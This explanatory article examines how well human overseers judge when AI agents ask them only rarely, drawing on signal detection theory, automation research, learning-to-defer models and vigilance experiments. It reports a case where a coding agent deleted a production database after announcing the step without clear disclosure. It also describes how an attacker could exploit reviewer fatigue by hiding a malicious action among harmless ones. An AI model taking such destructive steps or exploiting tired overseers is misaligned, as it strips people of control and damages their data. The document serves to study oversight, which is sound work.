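# How well people judge when an AI asks them only rarely

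## What it means for an AI to ask rarely

Organisations that use AI systems commonly rely on human oversight, where a person can approve, correct or stop what the system does. AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks in many steps, now work alone for long stretches and ask that person only about the occasional hard or dangerous decision. Suppose an engineer sets an agent to move a company's website to new servers and goes to bed. After seven hours of working alone, the agent finds an old database that nothing seems to use and stops to ask whether it may delete it. The engineer has seen none of the night's work and no longer manages databases by hand. The agent has sent a dozen such requests this year, and every action it asked about was harmless.

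The engineer is the overseer, the person an AI system asks for a judgment, an approval or an instruction. A request is any occasion when the system stops and asks, and a bad request is one the overseer should refuse or correct.

Something close to this happened in February 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses. He described it, under the name alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers according to a file that records what already exists. He had changed computers and left the file behind, so the agent began to build duplicates of things he already had. He told it to clear them up and went to fetch the file. The agent then said it would delete the duplicates through Terraform, since Terraform had made them. That seemed logical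 to him, so he let it go ahead. He had not noticed that the agent had meanwhile loaded the old file, which listed the live systems of his course platform. The command erased the platform's database, with two and a half years of students' work, and Amazon's support staff took a day to restore it. Fortune (2026) attributed the root cause to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The case is milder than the imagined one, because the agent announced the step without asking, and did so after about an hour's work. Even so, Grigorev was awake, at his desk and used to managing servers with Terraform, and the agent's message left out the one fact he lacked about the current state of the work.

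### The forms a request can take

An AI may ask its overseer for a yes or no (may it delete a database?), a fact (is that road closed?), a choice between plans, or a demonstration of what to do. People who help driverless cars remotely handle several of these kinds of request. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven vehicle companies, lists "guidance, approvals, or clarifications".

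Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, a programming agent. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping. In 35 percent the agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 21 percent to gather diagnostic information or test results, in 13 percent to clarify a vague instruction, in 12 percent to get passwords or other access, and in 11 percent to get approval before acting. The figures seem to exclude the permission prompts that Claude Code showed by default before each action at the time, since those interrupt a turn without ending it.

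The designer can partly choose what form a request takes. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish a user who acts as a consultant, supplying preferences and direction, from one who acts as an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot continue alone or needs sign-off on something consequential. In their example, an agent about to write a report might ask a consultant what the report should achieve, whereas it would pick a format itself and ask an approver to confirm it. They worry that approvers will come to rubber-stamp requests.

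Most of the evidence on how well people judge rare cases concerns yes-or-no detection, where each case has a right answer and an experimenter can count the errors. It applies best to approvals and less well to requests where a person must devise a plan from scratch and may fail by not thinking of a good one. Choosing between plans falls in the middle, since an overseer can correctly pick the better of two plans and still let a bad request through if both would destroy the data.

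### Four things "rarely" can mean

In the example of the sleeping engineer, four different conditions hold at once:

- Few requests reach the overseer.
- Few of the requests that arrive are bad. The share that is bad is the prevalence.
- The overseer seldom does the underlying work, and so gets little practice at it.
- The overseer has not followed the case, and is "out of the loop": a machine has been running the process, and the person lacks current knowledge of it.

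These conditions no longer all occur together when one person serves many machines. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants answer specific requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously. How often the cars ask is unknown, since all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office. If each car asked once a day, requests would be rare for the car, but each assistant's desk would receive one about every 34 minutes, day and night, and one person serving the whole fleet would receive more than two a minute. Such a person would get plenty of practice at answering and, with a car at home, would keep up their driving skills, but would start each case without having followed what led up to it.

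The number of requests and the prevalence of bad actions among them can move in opposite directions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a filter that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built for his coding agent. A small model approved the routine actions, about 90 percent of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person. In an invented example that keeps the 90 percent figure, the agent attempts 1,000 actions, 10 of them bad, and the filter wrongly approves one of the bad ones among its 900. The person now sees 100 requests instead of 1,000, and nine are bad instead of ten. Requests have become ten times rarer, while prevalence has risen from 1 percent to 9 percent. If the developers then improve the agent so that it attempts only one bad action in 1,000, and leave the filter alone, the person still sees about 100 requests, and at most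 one is bad.

A person can also be in practice without knowing the case, or the reverse. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. He writes software for a living, so he was in practice, but if the agent had asked him something at 4 a.m., he would not have known what it had been doing. A plant operator who watches the instruments every shift but has not run the process by hand for years knows the state of the plant but is out of practice. A good written summary could help Zhou catch up, but it would not restore the operator's lost skill.

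### Counting right and wrong answers

Researchers usually describe approve-or-refuse requests in the terms of signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study people who look for faint or uncertain signals. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

Refusing a bad request is a hit, approving one is a miss, and refusing a good one is a false alarm. The table gives invented counts for two overseers who each answer the same 1,000 requests, 20 of which are bad.

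| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a bad request (hit) | 14 | 10 |
| Approves a bad request (miss) | 6 | 10 |
| Refuses a good request (false alarm) | 49 | 15 |
| Approves a good request | 931 | 965 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.56 | 1.08 |

The theory supposes that each request leaves the overseer with an impression of how wrong it looks. Good requests scatter around a low value and bad ones around a higher value, in two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations: how well the person can tell bad from good, whatever their readiness to say "bad". The criterion, c, is the point beyond which the person refuses, measured from halfway between the peaks. A higher c means that the person demands more evidence before refusing. With H for the share of bad requests that the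 overseer refuses and F for the share of good ones,

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Overseer A has H = 14/20 = 0.70 and F = 49/980 = 0.05. The corresponding positions are 0.52 and −1.64, which give a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of 0.56.

The two overseers are equally good at telling bad requests from good ones. B merely wants more evidence before refusing, and so makes 25 mistakes in all against A's 55, while letting through half of the bad requests. A person who approved everything unread would make only 20 mistakes and be right 98 percent of the time. When bad requests are rare, then, overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure of oversight. (Where the criterion ought to lie depends on the prevalence and on what each kind of mistake costs.)

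Separating d′ from c also helps to identify what has gone wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which the overseers are language models, considers what happens when an overseer sees a long record of how an AI reached its recommendation. The record might be so convincing that errors become harder to spot, which would lower d′. Or the overseer might be unable to verify much of the record and start refusing sound work, which would move c and could leave d′ unchanged. A count of mistakes would not distinguish these two problems, which need different remedies.

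Sensitivity depends on the request as well as on the person. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, and it distinguishes whether the telling cues are accessible, observable and timely from whether the person notices them. In Grigorev's case, the agent's message lacked those cues. It did not identify which file the agent had loaded, so even a careful reading could not have shown him whether the deletion was harmless or ruinous.

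All of this is hard to measure on the job, because an overseer may meet fewer than twenty bad requests in several years. Even with twenty, catching fourteen is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. Researchers get round this by making bad requests more common or by planting requests with a known right answer. Both methods raise the prevalence of bad requests, which may change the behaviour the researchers want to measure.

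### Bainbridge's argument

The claim that people are badly prepared for rare requests is much older than AI agents. The usual starting point is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the claim about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they could not think how to automate. Operators must then handle abnormal situations without the routine work that used to prepare them.

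She described the loss of three kinds of competence. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent his time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". When he takes over, he may make the process oscillate and then be unable to tell whether the plant or his own handling is at fault. Knowledge of how the plant works also suffers, because people retrieve best what they use often and gain this knowledge only by trying things and seeing the result. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills. The third kind is awareness of what the process is doing now. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up this awareness, but someone who must act at once has no time to do so.

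When an automatic system hands over to its operator, something is probably wrong and unusual actions are needed. The operator therefore needs to be more skilled than average just when he is likely to be less skilled. Frequent alarms would at least keep him in practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

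She also raised an objection that bears directly on approvals. If engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, he cannot check those decisions one by one. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear on what basis.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by a handful of studies, and it applies unevenly to AI requests. Much of the trouble she described comes from time pressure, and she granted that people without it can be impressive problem solvers. A software agent that wants to delete a database can usually wait half an hour while its overseer investigates, though the overseer doesn't have to investigate. A driverless car has less time, but can often pull over. An agent that stops and asks also spares the person from watching for the moment when something needs attention, but only as long as the agent recognises that moment.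 Feng and colleagues point out that it may be hard for an agent to determine which actions are consequential. Bainbridge had raised the same problem by asking who notices when the alarm has failed.

The parts of Bainbridge's argument about skill and about the current state of the work do not depend on haste, so they carry over more directly. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies them to agents and argues that extended use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It adds that the overseer of an agent, unlike Bainbridge's operators, is usually also its user, and so must judge the safety of each step while wanting the job finished.

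### How rare asking has become

Developers have to decide how often an agent should ask, and Anthropic says it aims to train Claude to pause neither too often nor too rarely. In August 2026 the company changed Claude Code's default settings so that it asks much less often. Previously, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default, and users approved 97 percent of the prompts. Under the new default, "auto mode", a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) examines each action and blocks those that look harmful. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that across all use of Claude Code, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. She doesn't give the actual times, and removing the routine prompts was bound to cause some increase.

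According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), when an action is blocked, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approvals. The agent therefore asks users about fewer actions, and a larger share of those is probably dangerous, as with Zhou's filter. The requests also follow longer stretches of work that nobody has watched. Some engineers return to manual approvals when a mistake could do serious damage. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and checks each step by hand, as Anthropic recommends for such high-stakes changes.

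## Mathematical models of asking a fallible person

A developer who lets an agent ask less often relies on it to ask at the right moments and on the person to answer well. Theorists have mostly studied these two problems separately. Those who study when to ask usually assume that the person's judgment stays the same however rarely the agent asks. In a smaller, newer group of models, the person can tire, lose interest or forget.

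### A mentor who never changes

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a long series of T situations. At each step it either acts or asks its overseer, whom they call the mentor. The mentor answers by showing what he or she would do, so the agent is asking for a demonstration rather than an approval.

Each action's payoff is the probability that it does not cause a catastrophe, meaning a harm that nobody can undo, given that none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, which is its chance of getting through the whole series without a catastrophe. Small risks therefore add up over many actions. An agent that takes a thousand actions, each safe with probability 0.999, avoids catastrophe with probability of only about 0.37. Most learning algorithms instead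 maximize the sum of the payoffs, so later successes can make up for an early disaster. In this model, the agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues make two assumptions about the mentor. The mentor follows a fixed policy, possibly an imperfect one, that links each situation to an action. And the mentor's answers carry over to similar situations, which they call local generalization:

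|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Here π(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and L is a constant. If the mentor has shown that one empty test database is safe to delete, deleting a nearly identical one is nearly as safe.

Even with such a mentor, an agent that asks rarely can be almost certain to fail. The proof uses situations on a line that is cut into sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the next. In an invented example with a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrongly in about half of them. Over a million steps these risks add up, leaving the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance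 of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. The theorem is that, for any agent whose requests become a vanishing share of its steps, there are situations in which the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's approaches 1.

The way out is to suppose that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. (Plaut and colleagues make this exact with the VC and Littlestone dimensions, two standard measures of how varied the answers from a class of policies can be.) Their algorithm gives a weight to each candidate policy. At every step it does the following:

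1. With a small fixed probability it asks the mentor, and then lowers the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently.
2. Otherwise it picks a candidate at random according to the weights and looks up the action that this candidate proposes.
3. If the mentor has already shown that action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent takes it. If not, the agent asks.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As T grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero. So does its regret, which is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

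The share of steps with a request may fall very slowly. If a single number describes each situation, the upper bound on that share shrinks as T to the power −1/6, where T is the number of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The series must then be a million times longer for the bound to fall tenfold. If ten numbers describe each situation, it must be 10⁴² times longer. A real agent might need fewer requests than the bound allows, but the theorem does not justify an agent that asks only a dozen times a year.

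### When the mentor gets worse

Regret measures how much worse the agent does than its mentor, so an agent with low regret can still do badly if its mentor does. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999999 at each step has a 37 percent chance of getting through a million steps without one, and an agent with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this. They think that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use the agent where no such person exists.

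In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that must earn rewards as well as stay safe, in environments where some actions cannot be undone. They too measure regret against a mentor who may be mediocre. They describe a 2019 model by Kosoy in which the agent can outperform its mentor, but only if the mentor never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one.

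A person who gets worse between requests has no fixed policy, so the guarantee does not cover them. An invented formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose an overseer's accuracy after some days without practice is

0.60 + 0.35 × exp(−days/90).

The last column of the table gives the sensitivity, d′, that would produce this accuracy if half of all requests were bad and the overseer had no bias toward judging them good or bad.

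| Days without practice | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 92% | 2.9 |
| 30 | 85% | 2.1 |
| 90 | 73% | 1.2 |
| 365 | 61% | 0.5 |

In this formula, half of what the person can lose is gone after 62 days. That speed is plausible because *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) fits a curve of the same shape to a meta-analysis of skill loss and gets half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. The floor of 60 percent is a guess.

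Suppose that the overseer's only practice is answering requests and, generously, that a single answer fully restores the skill. An agent that asks every week gets the right answer 92 percent of the time, and one that asks every year gets it 61 percent of the time. As the agent asks less often, the accuracy of the answers falls towards its minimum. The agent would still have the overseer's earlier, good answers for familiar situations, but the bad new answers would come in unfamiliar situations, where it has no other guidance.

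### How much evidence the overseer should demand

An overseer who tried only to make as few mistakes as possible would catch a smaller share of bad requests when they are rare, even if the overseer stayed perfectly alert and never lost skill. This is because minimizing mistakes requires a higher criterion for rejecting a request when bad requests are rare.

Let x be the impression that a request leaves, with the peak for good requests at 0 and the peak for bad ones at d′. The overseer should refuse when approving has the higher expected cost:

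p × (cost of a miss) × f_bad(x) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm) × f_good(x),

where p is the prevalence and the two f's are the heights of the bell curves at x. Dividing through, the overseer should refuse when f_bad(x)/f_good(x) exceeds

β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

For two bell curves of equal width this ratio of heights is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best threshold:

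x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

The first term is the midpoint between the peaks, so the second is the criterion c. The overseer should raise c as bad requests become rarer. The table shows three invented cases for an overseer with a d′ of 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | same as a false alarm | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 2% | same as a false alarm | 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% |
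| 2% | 49 times a false alarm | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |

The hit rate falls from 84 to 17 percent with no change in d′. If 20 of 1,000 requests are bad, an overseer with the 17 percent hit rate lets through about 17 bad ones and wrongly refuses one or two good ones. Someone who approves everything unread makes 20 mistakes, and this overseer makes about 18, so careful reading is hardly worth the effort if all mistakes are equally bad.

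Treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a mistaken refusal exactly offsets the low prevalence of bad requests and restores the hit rate. The overseer then catches 17 bad requests but refuses about 172 in all, so nine refusals in ten are mistaken. Deleting a customer database could easily be more than 49 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. But overseers are guided by the consequences they face themselves. A mistaken refusal delays work they want finished, while the damage from a miss may fall on customers or a colleague.

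Losing skill makes the effect of rarity much worse, because the formula divides ln(β) by d′. If d′ drops from 2 to 1, with a prevalence of 2 percent and equal costs, the best threshold rises to 4.4 and the overseer catches fewer than one bad request in 2,000. At those costs, someone who can barely tell good requests from bad ones does best to approve almost every request. With the higher cost of a miss, the same person would catch 69 percent of the bad requests and wrongly refuse 31 percent of the good ones.

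The formula describes how a person should set their criterion, given the costs and the right value of p. Experiments on searching for rare targets test whether people actually shift their criterion this way.

### What a filter does to the odds

As with Zhou's filter, the choice of which actions to ask about changes p. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and asks about 100 of them, including 15 of the harmful ones (these numbers are also invented). Prevalence rises from 0.2 percent among all actions to 15 percent among the requests. The agent takes the other five harmful actions without asking, so no overseer can catch more than 15 of the 20.

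Whether the filter helps depends on how much better the person judges when harmful actions make up a larger share of the requests. Someone who caught 20 percent of the harmful actions when asked about everything stopped four. With the filter, that person must catch more than four of the 15, or about 27 percent, to stop more in total.

The threshold formula suggests that this requirement is easy to meet. An overseer with a d′ of 2 who minimises mistakes catches 2 percent of bad requests at a prevalence of 0.2 percent and 55 percent at a prevalence of 15 percent, so the overseer stops eight harmful actions with the filter and less than one without it. A good filter probably also makes the person's job harder, since the harmless actions it passes on are the ones that look harmful. But d′ would have to fall from 2 to about 1.3 before the overseer with the filter caught only four.

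Work with real people gives some support for this. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. The best policy it identified lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and hands the uncertain ones to people. That policy also depends on the AI's confidence being informative. In the example above, the agent was confidently wrong about the five harmful actions it did not ask about.

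### Systems that track the person's reliability

An agent could also take the person's reliability into account when it decides whether to ask. This is the idea of learning to defer, a family of machine-learning methods that train a classifier together with a rule for handing cases to an expert. In the standard version, the system hands over case x when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess:

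P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(classifier's best guess is right | x).

The left-hand side stays fixed over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) replaces it with P_t, the chance that the expert is right at time t. One version of the system estimates P_t with a recurrent neural network, which receives the expert's most recent known result and can also learn regular patterns, such as a decline in accuracy through the working day.

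Mou and colleagues tested their system mainly on simulated experts. In one test the system sorted sequences of 50 images and could pass any of them to an expert whose accuracy was modelled on a real annotator's record. For an annotator whose accuracy fell sharply after the thirtieth image, the version with the neural network raised the combined accuracy of human and machine from 90.4 to 93.7 percent. For two steadier annotators the gains were 2.2 and 0.9 points. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though with only 200 answers from each annotator the researchers could not confirm the smallest. In a test on chest X-rays, the expert tired over the working week, an effect the researchers exaggerated to make differences between methods visible. Performance rose from 0.79 to 0.84 on a standard scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

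Under this rule, the system asks a less reliable expert less often. That lets a tired expert rest, but it can make an out-of-practice expert worse. In the invented formula above, accuracy falls to 80 percent after 50 days without a case. From then on, the system would keep every case that the classifier is more than 80 percent sure of, the person would get even less practice, and nothing in the rule would reverse the decline. Mou and colleagues do not model this, since their expert's accuracy depends on the time and not on the number of cases handled. They do note that a system that rarely defers cannot detect that an expert has recovered, because it gets the expert's results only on the cases it hands over.

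They suggest handing over a case now and then just to find out how well the expert is doing. They point to methods that already do this, such as the one in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026). In one of that paper's tests, three experts gradually exchange specialities, so the system has to keep finding out who is good at what. These exploratory cases might also give practice to an overseer who lacks it, though neither paper examines this.

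### Models of a tired overseer

Two models from 2026 make the person's accuracy depend on how much the system asks, and both are about asking too much.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), the simulated person's accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. For one set of images, the simulated people start at 70 to 90 percent accuracy, peak at 80 to 100 percent after 5 to 20 cases, and then fall towards 40 or 50 percent. Only the cases that the system hands over tire the person. Each decision to ask therefore affects the quality of later answers, so the system learns to save the person for cases that justify the effort. The system beat earlier methods at every level of human involvement that Zhang and colleagues tested.

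In this model, only the warm-up makes people perform worse when requests are rare, because someone who gets two cases in a session never reaches their peak. But the simulation resets the person at the start of every session to represent a night's rest, so someone who last saw a case a year ago starts at the same level as someone who saw one yesterday.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea to coding agents. He labelled 125 agent actions by hand, most of them hard to judge, and had a language model score how risky each one was. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability was 100 percent for the first C reviews and then fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a floor of 20 percent. With C set at 25, reliability reaches the floor at the sixty-fifth review.

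| Reviews before fatigue sets in (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at the best share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was always worse than sending about two thirds. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the system sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40 percent chance of success. If it sent 26 percent, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

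Turan acknowledges that the best share is below 100 percent because he assumed that reviewers tire, and that the curve uses no human data. Two thirds is also far from rare. It is that high because the scoring model could not reliably identify dangerous actions, which made it risky to withhold any from the reviewer. Most importantly, he assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, so an overseer who gets one request a year performs at their best in his simulation.

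### The cost of paying for attention

An overseer who is neither tired nor out of practice may still decide that checking isn't worth it. Suppose that a firm pays a reviewer a bonus for each correct output, that checking an output costs the reviewer one dollar's worth of effort, and that a check always finds the error if there is one (invented numbers). The reviewer gains from checking only when the AI has made an error, which happens with probability p. Checking therefore pays only if

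p × bonus ≥ $1.

A $10 bonus is enough when the error rate is 10 percent, but at 0.1 percent the bonus must be $1,000. The firm must pay it for nearly every output, including the 99.9 percent that were already correct.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, a firm in this position may rationally delay adopting a better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua also models people as making less effort when the AI improves, so a better algorithm can lead to worse results from the person and the AI together. He tested the model on 181 recruiters.

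Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, and workers care only about their expected pay, then maintaining any given level of effort costs at least a constant divided by p. Cleverer schemes, such as bonuses for a high overall score, may cost less, but the cost still grows without limit as p goes to zero. Random spot checks of ordinary outputs don't help, because nearly all of those outputs are correct whether or not a worker reviewed them. The proofs assume that firms can't fine workers. A firm that could fine them heavily for each miss would not need to pay such bonuses.

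Planting errors does work in their model. The firm deliberately makes the AI's output wrong in a small share of cases and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. In the example, planting errors in 2 percent of outputs and paying $50 for each one caught makes checking worth a dollar to the reviewer however good the AI is, and costs the firm about a dollar per output instead of $1,000. This works only if the reviewer cannot tell planted errors from real ones. Planting also raises the prevalence of errors, here from 0.1 to about 2.1 percent, which lowers the threshold at which a reviewer who minimises mistakes should refuse. Yin and colleagues do not discuss this side effect.

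For an overseer who sees only the requests, p is the prevalence of errors among those requests, not the agent's overall error rate. A good filter therefore lowers the bonus needed to keep the overseer attentive. In the example of the 10,000 actions, the bonus falls from $500 when the agent asks about everything to $6.67 when it asks about 100. An overseer who owns whatever is at risk needs no bonus, and should check whenever p times the possible loss exceeds the effort of checking. At a prevalence of 0.2 percent, five minutes of checking is worthwhile if a miss would lose more than about 42 hours of work, and most people would lose more than that with a production database.

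### Models of an overseer who loses practice

At least two models from 2026 deal directly with disuse. In Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), *Managing the Human Fallback*, a firm chooses how much of the work to route through a person who is less capable than the AI but must take over when it fails. They call this share engagement, h, and it can take the form of hands-on work, closer review or more frequent requests. The person's skill erodes when the AI does the work, at a rate γ, and grows when an engaged person has to deal with the AI's failures, at a rate φ. If the AI fails with probability π, skill holds steady when

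h = γ / (φπ + γ).

With the rates in one of Singh and colleagues' figures (φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3), the person must take part in 57 percent of the work if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, 86 percent if it fails 10 percent of the time, and 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. The share rises because the person learns less from each hour of involvement when failures are rarer. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, puts rough estimates for whole occupations into the same formula and gets 92 percent for radiologists and 75 percent for software developers.

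These high figures depend on the basic model's assumption that a person learns nothing from an AI that never fails. Singh and colleagues also consider versions in which an engaged person learns something whether or not the AI fails. In these versions, the share needed still rises as the AI improves, but it levels off below 100 percent. That level depends on how much a person learns from reading correct work, which cannot be determined from the model.

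As the AI becomes more reliable, a firm that wants a person only as a backup expects to need them less and so involves them less, which is the opposite of what the formula requires. Competition for staff can reduce this effect, since workers prefer jobs that build their skills.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, bring disuse into the signal detection model. An organisation has people and an automatic checker looking for the same errors, and the evidence from the two adds up in units of d′²:

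d′² = 0.25 + (trained human skill) + (the checker's contribution).

People without special training can manage the 0.25. Skill fades each period unless practice or training renews it, and both cost money. The organisation bears the full cost of every error it misses and chooses the amount of practice that minimises its total costs, knowing that the checker will sometimes be unavailable. Gan and Gan computed the outcome after the checker had worked for a long time, with a 5 percent false alarm rate throughout.

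| Automatic checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the model, extra human skill catches so few additional errors when the best checker is in use that the organisation stops paying for practice, even though nobody is complacent or careless. When the checker fails, people find about a fifth of the errors and need several periods of retraining to recover. An overseer is in much the same position when an agent stops to ask about something the agent cannot judge, and a single request leaves no time for retraining.

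The organisation with the best checker nevertheless misses fewer errors in the long run, 8.8 percent against 15.0 percent with the worst. Letting skill lapse can therefore be sensible if all errors are equally harmful and equally likely at any time, but it is a bad choice if the errors that reach people unaided are the most serious. To guard against that, the organisation could require people to be able to catch half of all errors without help at any time, which would add about 15 percent to its costs with the best checker. It could also have its people refuse more readily while the checker is down. Accepting 20 percent false alarms instead of 5 raises detection at the moment the checker fails from 21.5 to 50.6 percent, with no extra training.

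None of these models includes both fatigue and disuse, so none can give the best number of requests for one person. Comparing two of the assumed curves does suggest that the two problems arise at very different request rates. If Turan's middle value of 25 reviews is a day's capacity, and skill fades as in the invented formula, an overseer who gets anywhere from one request a week to 25 a day stays above 90 percent accuracy. This assumes that every request counts as practice. If people learn only from the AI's failures, as in the basic model of Singh and colleagues, approving harmless requests gives them no practice. An overseer who answers one request a week, with 2 percent of requests bad, would then see about one bad request a year and would be back at 61 percent accuracy.

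## Experiments on keeping watch for rare signals

Turan's curve for a tiring reviewer was an assumption, but since the 1940s psychologists have measured how well people keep watch. During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips that marked German submarines. They missed more blips as a patrol went on, although they were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

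### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth reduced the job to watching a clock with one hand and a blank face, according to *Vigilance*, Judi See's 2014 review of the research for people who post guards at nuclear sites. The hand jumped 0.3 inches around the edge every second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches, and the subject had to press a key. A session lasted two hours, with about 12 double jumps in each half-hour, according to io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. That makes about 48 signals in 7,200 jumps, a prevalence of about 0.7 percent. The signals in such tasks are faint, but people can see them clearly if they have just been warned.

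Detections fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on tank crews. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that a telephone call, a half-hour's rest or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, but urging subjects to pay special attention had no effect.

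Later experimenters found the same pattern in hundreds of studies. The full loss typically occurs within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. In very demanding tasks it can begin within a few minutes. The loss is not always large. *Predicting Human Performance III*, an early synthesis of studies with simple visual signals, describes it as rapid but small.

### What makes the decrement larger or smaller

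The event rate, which is how often a watcher has to inspect something, strongly affects performance even when nearly everything inspected is harmless. In an experiment by Lanzetta and colleagues that See describes, subjects saw pairs of bars at 6, 12, 24 or 48 pairs a minute. One group had to report when one bar was taller than the other. The other group had to report when both bars were taller than usual, so they had to remember the usual height. The group comparing the bars directly did equally well at every rate up to 24 and worse at 48. The group relying on memory was already doing worse at 24, and caught fewer signals overall.

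A faster stream with the same number of signals has a lower prevalence. Other researchers added signals to keep the prevalence equal, and people still did worse at the faster rate, so lower prevalence doesn't fully explain the result. People also do worse when events come at irregular times, probably because they can't rest between events.

In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the probability of a signal. Every two seconds their subjects saw a row of six disks, and they had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When such rows were more common, subjects caught a larger share of them and raised more false alarms, so their criterion was lower, as it should be under the threshold formula. Over time, hits and false alarms both tended to fall, while sensitivity (d′) stayed the same. Klein and Feltmate note that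 the criterion rose more over time when signals were rare.

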